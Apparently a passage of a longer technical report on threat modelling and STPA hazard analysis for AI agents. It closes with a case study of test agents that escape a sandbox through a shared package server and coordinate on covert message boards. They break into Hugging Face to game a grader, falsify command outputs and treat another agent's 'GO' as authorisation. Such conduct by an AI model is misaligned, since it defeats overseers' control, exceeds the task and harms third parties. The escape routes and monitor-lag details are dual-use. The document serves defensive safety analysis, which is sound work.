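A link is a route that agents could use, so 1,225 links don't mean that any agents are cooperating. The same links might also carry a mistake, such as a faulty package that 49 agents install. Counting links is useful because the company can reduce the number without deciding whether its agents would ever act together.

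The zero applies only to the package server. The agents also share the repository, and two agents remain linked if any store links them. To separate them there too, the company would have to stop each agent from reading the others' proposed changes. The agents would still read accepted changes, but a person would have examined those first. Covert channels of the kind Lampson described would also remain.

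With separate stores, each agent would have to build packages that another agent has already built. A shared store that agents can read but only staff can write to would reduce this repeated work. Like separate stores, it links no pairs of agents, but staff have to add the packages.

Warnings about sharing resources are much older than AI agents. Hernan and colleagues, for example, list "Beware of shared resources" as a design principle. In the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, a package service with shared writable storage connected runs that were supposed to be isolated, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

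### Turning threats into hazards

A list of threats doesn't say what has to be true for the system to be safe. For that, the engineer can restate a threat as a hazard in four steps:

- Name the loss that people care about.
- Describe the state of the system that could lead to it, leaving out the cause.
- Write a constraint that prevents that state.
- Decide what evidence would show that the constraint holds.

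The table does this for three of the new threats.

| Threat | Loss | Hazardous state | Constraint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sends private code out of the company. | The company's code is no longer secret. | Private code is on its way to a destination that the company has not approved. | No part of the system that handles private code, or acts on requests from a part that does, can send data to an unapproved destination. | Engineers try to send a harmless marked file out by every route on the diagram, and separate network equipment confirms that none gets through. |
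| An agent reports that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't. | Customers lose data because of the bug. | The company has released software with a bug that its records list as fixed. | A bug stays open until a test that agents cannot edit fails on the old code and passes on the new code. | Engineers submit changes that they know don't fix the bug, and it stays open. Staff also retest a random sample of closed bugs. |
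| The agents submit more changes than the reviewer can read. | Customers lose data or service because of a harmful change. | The company has released software with a change that nobody has examined. | The queue accepts only as many changes as the reviewer has time to read, and only changes that the reviewer has accepted go into a release. | Records show enough time spent on each change, and the reviewer rejects faulty changes that engineers have planted. |

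The first hazard connects the two passes. Private code could also leave because an outsider's server poses as the model, a threat that only the asset pass found. Both threats lead to the same hazardous state, so one constraint can cover them, but the company must also verify that an approved destination is what it appears to be.

The phrase "or acts on requests from a part that does" is there because an agent that cannot contact a public site itself may be able to ask the package server to do so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the relevant principle complete mediation, which means that a reference monitor must check every request that crosses the boundary. The company could satisfy it by having staff choose which packages the server copies, but the agents would then have to wait whenever they needed a new one.

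For the second hazard, the test has to fail on the old code, because a test that always passes would prove nothing. Someone other than the agent must write it, which takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Even then, a change could handle the exact case in the test but fail on similar ones. Staff who retest closed bugs should therefore use different inputs.

The third constraint is the most expensive. Suppose each of the 50 agents submits six changes a day and each change takes ten minutes to review. Reading all 300 would take 50 hours. A reviewer with six hours a day can read 36, so the company would need nine reviewers, or most of the agents would have to wait. Its managers might prefer to let low-risk changes through unread, but they would then be accepting the hazard for those changes and should say so.

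Engineers can gather most of this evidence without relying on the model to behave well. They test the safeguards with files and changes they prepared themselves, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model can tell that it is being tested. The evidence about the reviewer is the weakest, because a reviewer who knows that engineers plant faulty changes may read more carefully for a while. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes human failure among the things a secure design must allow for.

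### Repeating the analysis on another system

*Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026) gives four questions that any threat model should answer, which provide a convenient order for the whole procedure.

**What are we working on?**

1. Draw the people, programs, stores and connections, and write down any assumptions, such as who is allowed to upload packages.

**What can go wrong?**

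2. Treat the model as an asset. Go through each element and ask the STRIDE questions that apply to it.
3. Redraw the model as an outside party with a trust boundary around it. If there are several agents, draw at least two, and mark every store that both can use.
4. For each connection and each letter, complete the sentence "Through this connection, the model could…". Include connections that the model reaches through another part of the system.
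5. Combine the lists. Mark each threat as new, missed by the principal pass or changed in source, and give a ground for distrust for each new one.

**What are we going to do about it?**

6. Starting with the worst losses, turn threats into hazards and write a constraint for each.

**Did we do a good job?**

7. Collect the evidence for each constraint. Check that the diagram matches the system as built, and repeat the analysis when the connections or permissions change.

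### Where judgement comes in

Two competent engineers following these steps would produce different lists. They might start with different diagrams. The diagram above leaves out the people who write public packages, even though Hernan and colleagues warn that data has to come from somewhere. Drawing package authors as a rectangle with one connection would add five questions to the asset pass and six to the principal pass.

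The engineers might also disagree about which threats count as the same. An agent adding an unsafe package is similar to an outsider putting harmful code in a package, and merging the two would reduce the number of new threats from ten to nine. A company that already distrusts its developers would find even fewer new threats, because a developer can also weaken a test or report a false fix.

Experiments suggest that these differences can be large. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 22 small teams of master's students analysed the same home monitoring system. Some teams worked element by element and others by interaction, which is similar to going through the connections. Each team found between 0 and 10 correct threats, and on average only about 40% of the threats a team listed were correct. Neither method was significantly better.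 Most of the students were new to threat modelling, so experienced engineers may well be more consistent.

The teams found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of any other type. Four of the ten new threats in the invented example are of these two types, so beginners might have particular trouble with the principal pass.

### When to stop

The list of threats has no natural end, because an engineer can always describe an action in more detail or consider more combinations. The 50 agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a model could use the eight connections in 512 three-step sequences if it can reuse connections. Schneider criticises threat models that treat attacks as isolated events because they miss such sequences, but nobody could examine all of them by hand.

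A practical rule is to stop listing threats when new ones no longer require new constraints. For example, the same restriction on where an agent can send data prevents it from leaking either a design document or a source file, so the engineer can record both leaks as one threat.

Starting with the most serious losses also helps analysts find high-priority threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), two teams of experts analysed the same vehicle software. One used ordinary STRIDE and ranked the threats afterwards. The other first identified the most important assets and looked only for threats to those. The second team found twice as many high-priority threats, while the first found more medium- and low-priority ones. Only one team used each method, so the difference might have come from the people involved.

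Engineers can also shorten the list by ruling out some threats in advance, provided they record the decision. GTKlondike excluded denial of service before starting a STRIDE analysis of a language model application, which was reasonable for a short introduction. Excluding it here would have removed the overloaded reviewer from the list, and with it the hazard that required the most resources to prevent.

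## Does hazard analysis from safety engineering find the same hazards?

In the coding-agent example, every hazard began as a listed threat, so any danger missing from the list of threats would also be missing from the hazards. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst instead starts with the losses and works down to the commands that could cause them, without first imagining an attacker.

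### The four stages of STPA

Engineers traditionally examined each component of a system separately. The *STPA Handbook* instead draws on systems theory, developed after the Second World War to cope with increasingly complex technology. In this view, an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components interact in ways nobody planned. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes confused operators, flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes analysts can find this way.

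In STPA, "control" means any command or constraint that one part of a system applies to another, such as a manager's instruction, a speed limit or a click on "send". The term "AI control" is much narrower and refers to safeguards against a model that may be trying to cause harm.

The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then write a constraint for each hazard, as in the coding-agent example.
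2. Draw the structure of commands and feedback. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends commands and gets information back. It also has a process model, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls.
3. Work out how each command could lead to a hazard. These are called unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen. The explanations are called loss scenarios.

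The third stage uses the same four questions for every command. Suppose the email assistant can flag messages that need its user's attention.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't give it. | A customer's complaint gets no flag. |
| Giving it causes a hazard. | The assistant flags so many newsletters that the user overlooks the complaint. |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. | The assistant flags the accountant's question the day after the tax deadline. |
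| It lasts too long or stops too soon. | The assistant removes the flag before the user has read the message. |

The assistant that archives difficult messages and reports a clear inbox belongs in the first row. The analyst can find this problem without considering whether the assistant has goals of its own.

The analysis first considers motives at its fourth stage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes four places to look, following a later method by Thomas. The controller might decide badly despite having correct information, or because its information is wrong. It might also give the right command, but the command never arrives or doesn't have the expected effect. An assistant that has learned to keep the inbox looking clear and one that misunderstands which messages matter have both decided badly with correct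 information.

### A research agent of unknown trustworthiness

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an agent working inside an AI company. The agent plans and runs experiments, reads and writes the company's code, and browses the web. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, and the danger is that it sends the code to outsiders. The scenario comes from other researchers' sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

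Mylius lists six losses, including lost productivity and broken laws, and concentrates on the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. The analysis assumes that a threat model has already supplied 18 hazards, four of which appear in the paper:

- The agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders.
- It creates unauthorised communication channels.
- It hides sensitive data in output that looks harmless.
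- It puts back doors into code or systems.

The handbook advises leaving causes out of hazards, but all four of these hazards name the agent as the cause. A version without a cause, such as "Sensitive code has reached an outsider", would also cover an employee who emails the wrong file. Because distrust of the agent is built into the starting list, the study can't show that STPA would lead an analyst to distrust a model.

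The later stages add more. Mylius maps the commands and feedback between the company's staff, programs and models, then asks the four questions about each command. Most commands could be unsafe in several ways. Mylius examines four unsafe control actions in detail, chosen as a cross-section rather than as the most serious.

| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Does the finding depend on distrusting the agent? |
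|---|---|---|
| Staff delay shutting down the agent after it tries to send data out. | The company is under pressure to finish the research, and security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown. | No. Staff could delay in the same way after an attempt with any cause. |
| A command to reset the agent's memory doesn't work. | The reset function has a bug, and nothing confirms that the memory is empty. | Partly. Anyone could find the bug, but it matters mainly because the company is worried about what the agent might do with the memory. |
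| A human auditor reports that malicious work is trustworthy. | The agent has persuaded the auditor. | Yes, although an honest agent's mistaken explanation could also mislead an auditor. |
| The agent uses file storage to carry information across memory resets. | The designers assumed that the agent would use files only for its tasks. | Yes. Otherwise, saved notes would usually be harmless. |

In the delayed shutdown, the safeguards work and staff detect the attempt. But they decide that closer monitoring will be enough while the agent finishes its work, and they underestimate the harm a leak would do. They could make the same decision if a stranger's prompt injection had caused the attempt, or if the agent had chosen the wrong address. Labelling the agent "untrusted" in a threat model wouldn't prevent that decision. Someone who isn't responsible for the research deadline needs the authority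 to stop the agent.

Mylius also records the opposite errors, in which staff shut the agent down when no data has left, or keep it off after fixing the problem. An engineer listing what the agent could do across a boundary would have no reason to include these errors, but the company loses research time when they happen. Carlucci and colleagues add that a false alarm can make people less willing to act on a later, genuine one.

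The file storage finding matters because the company resets the agent's memory to stop it building up information from one task to the next. The reset doesn't achieve that if files survive it and the agent can read them later. The designers need to decide what may persist between tasks and check that nothing else does. The finding doesn't mean that Mylius observed an agent using files this way, or that saving a file is suspicious.

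An engineer drawing trust boundaries could have found the same problem. In the coding-agent example, the package server mattered because two agents could use it. Here one agent uses the same store before and after the reset, so the engineer would have to draw the agent twice.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This is plausible, especially because the AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic method. However, Mylius compared STPA with a safety case sketch that was never meant to be complete, so it is unsurprising that STPA found additional causes. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same ones.

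On the effort STPA takes, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of a service. They identified defects that Google could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done earlier.

### A coding agent examined in three ways

Carlucci and colleagues studied the internal coding agent of a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assume the company already has reasonable safeguards, including monitoring, human review and restricted permissions. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The main finding from each of their three methods holds even if the agent is not hostile.

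**Commands with no named owner.** System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way to find gaps in a description of how a system should work. AI companies don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one based on safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. In particular, the public record doesn't say who has the job of

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
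- assessing catastrophic risk from the model's use inside the company
- pausing or restricting the model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires companies to assess the risk and report the incidents. A command that nobody is responsible for may never be given, which is the first kind of unsafe control action. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have assigned these jobs without disclosing it, so the finding is about what outsiders can verify.

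They also found that a named officer can authorise internal use of a model before a full audit, but that no named person can cut back its use. The second claim seems overstated, because their own table lets the same officer restrict deployment. Still, no named person can pause a model that is already running.

In their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues modelled three controllers: the safety and security staff, a software engineer, and the agent, which changes the company's code. They highlight a case in which monitoring is too slow, and the staff stop the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The staff may have recognised the danger but had to wait for a decision, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue.

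According to OpenAI's published description of its monitoring, review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent that starts another task immediately and acts every ten seconds would take about 180 more actions in that time.

Carlucci and colleagues propose the constraint that staff must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. Where they can't, the company should slow the agent or hold its outputs until the staff catch up. Holding outputs works well for code, because a proposed change does no harm while it waits, but much less well for actions that have to take effect immediately.

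Most of their 35 types of loss scenario are similarly ordinary. In one, each overseer assumes another is watching. In another, staff withdraw a permission but the agent can still use a login issued earlier. Only a few involve an agent resisting its overseers.

**Safeguards that erode.** The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with normal variations in people's work that combine to cause harm even though nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues identified four patterns:

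- Safeguards weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while reviewers face more and more changes.
- The company upgrades the model, but its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's code gradually becomes part of the tests and documentation that people use to judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

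Simultaneous weakening matters because the effects multiply. Suppose a company has three safeguards that each independently miss 10% of harmful changes. One harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each safeguard's miss rate doubles to 20%, the number that get past all three rises eightfold, to eight in 1,000.

These patterns are still predictions. FRAM is designed for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how work is supposed to happen. They also discarded an early pattern about data leaking because the safeguards they assumed made it unrealistic.

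FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it isn't suited to an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid monitoring. But such an agent could benefit from weakened safeguards even if it had done nothing to weaken them.

### Misalignment as a mistaken belief

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analysed a much simpler structure, in which a human controller oversees a system containing an AI by sending it commands and receiving feedback. The researchers considered how the AI could make each part of this loop fail, and turned their answers into a table of prompts for other analysts. They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages.

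Some of their causes match those in the other two studies. An AI may act faster than people can respond, so they have to predict what it will do and may predict badly. People may also know they should switch an AI off but refuse because their income or essential services depend on it. Mylius's delayed shutdown is a smaller version of this problem.

Barrett and colleagues treat misalignment partly as an error in the human controller's process model. The controller believes the AI pursues one goal, and every test fits that belief, but training has given the AI a slightly different goal. The same part of their analysis covers people who overestimate an AI's abilities and rely on it for work it can't do.

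This lets engineers include misalignment without treating the AI as an attacker. They can ask what evidence supports the controller's belief and how the controller would find out if that belief were wrong. For example, a user who believes the email assistant shows them everything important could test this by comparing a few summaries with the mailbox.

In another of their scenarios, an AI refuses a command because it recognises that obeying would be dangerous. A boundary analysis would probably record this as a threat, since an untrusted party has ignored an instruction. In a hazard analysis, the refusal might prevent the loss, though someone would still have to work out whether the AI was right.

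Barrett and colleagues leave out AI controllers, interactions between several AIs and malicious people. Their prompts therefore won't help with agents that act together. They don't claim that the list is complete or that their framework is better than others, and they didn't compare it with any.

### Two questions about the same system

An engineer drawing trust boundaries asks what a party could do across them, while one using STPA asks how a command could be unsafe. The table lists the hazards each approach is likely to identify, based on judgement rather than experimental results.

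| Danger | Trust-boundary analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the job of stopping an agent. | Easy to miss, because nothing crosses a boundary | Likely to find it, as a command that nobody gives |
| Staff stop an agent too late. | Easy to miss, because the staff are trusted | Likely to find it, as a command at the wrong time |
| An agent persuades a reviewer to accept harmful work. | Likely to find it | Likely to find it, if the analyst considers that the agent might try |
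| An agent sends private code through a permitted connection. | Likely to find it | Likely to find it, if the analyst treats sending data as a command |
| An outsider recovers private code by querying the model. | Likely to find it when treating the model as an asset | Easy to miss, because no command has gone wrong |
| Several safeguards weaken over a period of months. | Easy to miss, because the diagram shows the system at one moment | May find individual failures but not the shared trend |

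Every threat in the coding-agent table was an action by an outsider or an agent. The table listed no failures by the reviewer or by the managers who set the permissions, and the overloaded reviewer appeared only because the agents submitted too much work. In STPA, analysts ask the same four questions about the reviewer's decisions as about the agent's. A reviewer could accept a harmful change, reject an urgent repair, or approve a change before its tests had finished.

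Boundary analysis is better than STPA at prompting engineers to follow data. A shared store connects agents even if none of them commands another, and an analyst who draws only commands and feedback could leave the store out. Boundary analysis also makes engineers consider hostile behaviour by a particular party. STPA includes deliberate misconduct among the possible causes, but its four questions don't cover how a clever adversary would exploit a weakness.

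### STPA-Sec, the security version

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) adapted STPA for security under the name STPA-Sec. Its stages are nearly the same as STPA's, with vulnerabilities in place of hazards. The analyst focuses more on how the system's structure let it enter a vulnerable state than on the threat that exploited that state. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) compares this approach to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is.

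That makes STPA-Sec attractive for an AI model whose goals nobody knows. But engineers who know nothing about an attacker may also overlook ways it could get into the system.

Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) had this problem when they analysed a ship in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*. The ship's engine controller starts a pump that changes the amount of water in the ballast tanks, and the wrong amount could sink the ship. The researchers found 17 unsafe control actions. An attacker who had taken over the engine controller could cause several of them, but they could not use STPA-Sec to identify how the attacker would take it over.

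STRIDE had the opposite weakness. It listed the attacks on each component well but didn't cover the physical danger to the ship. Sahay and colleagues suggest using STRIDE threats as an input to STPA-Sec. For example, an attacker could pose as the engine controller and order the wrong water level, which connects a spoofing threat to the loss of a ship. The same approach would work for coding agents, where "an agent submits a change under another agent's name" could be one reason why "the reviewer accepts a harmful change".

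Yu and colleagues replaced STPA-Sec's diagram of commands with one of data flows, and asked how each function that handles data could become insecure. They did this because earlier researchers had reported that STPA-Sec gave little guidance on deliberate causes, neglected confidentiality and left out data exchanges unrelated to commands.

Researchers tried STPA-Sec and their new version of it on a system that unlocks a car with a smartphone. Every loss scenario from STPA-Sec had a counterpart in the new analysis, which also found others, such as an attacker using up computing resources so that the system responds late. STPA-Sec gave more detail about the situations in which problems arise. The researchers carried out both analyses themselves, which they acknowledge may have affected the results.

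### From a hazard to an enforceable rule

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for an AI agent. The example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the people affected. The user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment to the user's colleagues when it explains the change.

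Doshi and colleagues use steps adapted from STPA. They list the people affected and what each values, then treat the absence of each value as a possible loss. The user values privacy, while the user's colleagues want to hear about changes promptly. This leads to two requirements: emails must omit private details unless the user agrees to include them, and everyone attending an event must hear about any change to it.

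They then turn these requirements into rules that software outside the model can enforce. An information-flow rule blocks private data from reaching people who aren't entitled to it. A rule on the order of tool calls requires that every attendee be emailed immediately after each change. CaMeLoT can enforce similar temporal rules, and STPA gives engineers a systematic way to identify them.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the agent. Without the rules, an automated checker quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data, but with the rules it found none among all sequences up to a fixed length. They hadn't yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so it would fail if a tool marked a medical appointment as public.

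### Different analysts and missing data

Two teams using STPA on the same agent would probably get different results. Carlucci and colleagues say that analysts have to judge where the system ends, what counts as a controller and how to group the loss scenarios. The method makes these judgements visible so that others can challenge them.

Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues had operational data from a company, so Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their hazards and say they haven't confirmed that any occur in practice. A company could check some of the hazards with figures it may already collect, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the volume of agents' changes per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help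 an attacker.

Language models could reduce the work these analyses take. Carlucci and colleagues had one produce about 250 loss scenarios and another instance group them into types, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and identifies hazards that include unlogged calls to the model and a system description altered to steer the analysis.

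If the tool uses the same model that the engineers distrust, the model is helping to list its own possible misconduct, and a missing hazard would be hard to notice. It would be safer for people to write their own list first and use the model only to suggest additions, because its omissions would then do less damage.

Neither study had a comparison group, such as a second team analysing the same system by another method, so it is unclear whether experienced engineers in an ordinary workshop would have thought of the delayed shutdown or the missing owners anyway. Such comparisons are possible. Mbaka and Tuma's experiment compared two versions of STRIDE using student teams, and *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) evaluated STPA and other methods for conventional software.

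Mylius proposes a trial in which one or two people at an AI company apply STPA to a single threat model, compare the results with the hazards the company already knows about, and record the cost. Mylius would judge STPA by how many new loss scenarios it produced and how severe the losses were. Counting scenarios could mislead, though, because many may be of the same type. Carlucci and colleagues' 250 scenarios fell into 35 types when grouped. The company could also count how many new findings led it to change a safeguard.

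## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in show about trust boundaries?

Neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues had operational data from an AI company. In August 2026 OpenAI published such data in a technical report on how its agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, which begins two months before the break-in, when the company was still training the main model involved.

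| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message on an internal package server, asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights on the server. An alert leads staff to the run, but they let it continue. |
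| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic. OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the web. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19–21 July | An alert about its own systems leads OpenAI to the agents. It informs Hugging Face and then the public. |

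The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

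Agents divided up the work and adopted conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid disrupting one another. While active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. But agents sometimes ignored holds or overwrote each other's work.

These numbers are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that these agents made errors and sometimes described the attackers too charitably, and it could not rule out that the agents had lied.

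### What the agents were after

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, although some also looked for solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI instead describes the agents as cheating by looking for the test's solutions online.

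The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, explains that the company's version of the test did not check how the agents got their flags. They could have submitted the flags they already had, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The break-in combined two of the four grounds for distrust, own ends and joint action. No outsider steered the agents, and many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had asked them to pass a test in a particular way, but they tried to pass it by other means.

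### The boundary as built

OpenAI had safeguards against its own agents. Each one worked in a sandbox, in this case an isolated virtual computer, and most were supposed to have no contact with one another. OpenAI restricted network access separately, so that an agent could have a usable computer without open access to the internet. It says it was concerned about uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations and poor records of what a model did on the network.

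Because agents still needed software packages, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package server, so that sandboxes would not have to contact public sites. The server was itself a safeguard, and it stood on the boundary between the agents and the internet.

| Feature of the server | Why it was there | What else it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents used the same server. | To supply packages | Agents could see traces of one another's activity. |
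| Agents shared credentials to it. | To let them install packages | Agents could leave files for others to read, and the credentials did not show which agent had acted. |
| The server could reach the internet. | To download packages | Agents could get it to send other requests for them. |

Agents wrote and read notes on the first message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them, which did not require a software flaw. Getting the server to relay requests to the internet did involve a flaw, and agents then used the message board to tell others how to do it.

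### What a boundary analysis could have flagged

Suppose an engineer had diagrammed this system in early 2026 with the model as an untrusted principal, and had tried to complete the sentence "Through this connection, the model could…" for the package server. The engineer could plausibly have thought of three answers.

The model could leave data for other agents because the server was a shared store that agents could write to. 1,200 agents eventually used the board, which linked 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs of agents. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, and a shared writable store contradicts that intention whatever the agents do with it.

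The model could also use the server's internet access, which is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. A rule that sandboxes cannot reach the internet does not cover a server that can. The constraint on the invented company's coding agents did cover such indirect routes.

Finally, the model could attack the server. A server that separates an untrusted party from the internet is part of the trusted computing base. METR understood that Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. That design may be acceptable for a company's own programmers, but it is poorly suited to parties who are supposed to be isolated.

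At least 96 of the transcripts METR reviewed contained command outputs that agents had falsified, although all the cases it found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but both suggest that investigators can rely on a record only if the agent cannot change it or the program that produces it.

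### Repairing the flaw but not the route

OpenAI's repairs in early July show the difference between removing a threat and enforcing a constraint. Staff blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents reached the internet through it at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later.

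Each repair dealt with something the agents had already done. The server still stood between the agents and the internet, and its software had other flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. The server violated a constraint such as "nothing an agent can send requests to may reach an unapproved destination", so enforcing that constraint would have required a different change. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the server from this environment.

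### What the analysis would probably have missed

No data flow diagram would have revealed the particular flaws. An engineer could have listed "an agent exploits an unknown flaw in the server" as a threat, but would then have had to decide how seriously to take it. An engineer can distrust a model's intentions and still not know how skilled it is. One who assumed that finding such flaws took an expert weeks might reasonably have ranked this threat near the bottom.

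After the rebuild, agents made a second message board that would also have been easy to miss. They put messages in folder names instead of files, which METR says they could do with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. This complicates the advice that agents should be able to read a shared store but only staff should be able to write to it. The advice works only if using the store leaves no traces that other agents can see, and many ordinary servers keep such traces to save time. Lampson's work on covert channels was an early warning of this kind of problem.

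An analyst could have listed joint action by agents as a threat without foreseeing how readily they would join in. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% took part. OpenAI described one agent that hesitated because the task did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. It had accepted another agent as a principal in the alignment sense of the word, and nothing on the diagram would have shown that this could happen.

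A diagram of OpenAI's test environment would probably not have shown Hugging Face. The engineer drawing it would have ended it with a box marked "internet", which would have included other companies' servers and credentials that strangers had left exposed. STPA analysts are supposed to list harm to outsiders among the losses, and doing so would at least have made it clear that an escape could harm someone other than OpenAI.

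For Hugging Face, the agents were outside attackers, so ordinary asset-centred methods apply. Treating a model as an untrusted principal mainly helps the organisation that runs it.

### How well did Mylius's list match?

Mylius's 2025 analysis was about one research agent that might leak its company's code. It is a fairer test than any analysis written after the July 2026 break-in, because Mylius could not have known what would happen.

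| What Mylius listed | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates unauthorised communication channels. | Agents turned a package server into a message board. | Close, though Mylius had one agent in mind |
| The agent uses file storage to carry information across memory resets. | Agents left notes and files that agents in later runs picked up. | Close, though the information passed between agents |
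| Staff delay shutting down the agent. | Staff investigated on 27 June and let the run continue. | Close, though OpenAI doesn't say whether a deadline played a part |
| The agent sends the company's sensitive data to outsiders. | Agents took another company's data. | Weak |
| The agent persuades a human auditor that malicious work is trustworthy. | Agents tried to fool an automated grader and seldom tried to deceive people. | Weak |

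The break-in matches the mechanisms Mylius describes more closely than the losses. Mylius's list does not include hundreds of agents working together or an attack on a third party for a test score.

The break-in also partly matches the failed memory reset that Mylius describes. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' message board, but OpenAI had trained the research model while an earlier board was in use, and it found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Deleting the messages did not change the model's weights, and two days later the agents had a new board.

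### The trouble with hindsight

Matches are easy to find once the outcome is known. Mylius started from 18 hazards, and a list that long is likely to resemble some part of any serious incident. The principal pass alone found 17 threats in the small diagram of a company with 50 coding agents. It would find many more in a real research environment, and "agents exchange messages through the package server" might have looked less urgent than most of them. The invented company also had a shared package server, but this doesn't count as a prediction because the example was written after the break-in.

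The break-in surprised people who knew the field well. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "an absolutely wild incident". OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. It had also weighed security against usefulness, since agents need to install packages to do much of the work it wanted to measure.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim about its monitoring. The company now uses software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the software's detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is little evidence of how well the software would handle a different incident.

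A better test would be to have engineers analyse a running system, seal their results, and compare them a year later with whatever has gone wrong. They would also have to rank the threats beforehand, so that they couldn't succeed by listing everything.

### What had nothing to do with boundaries

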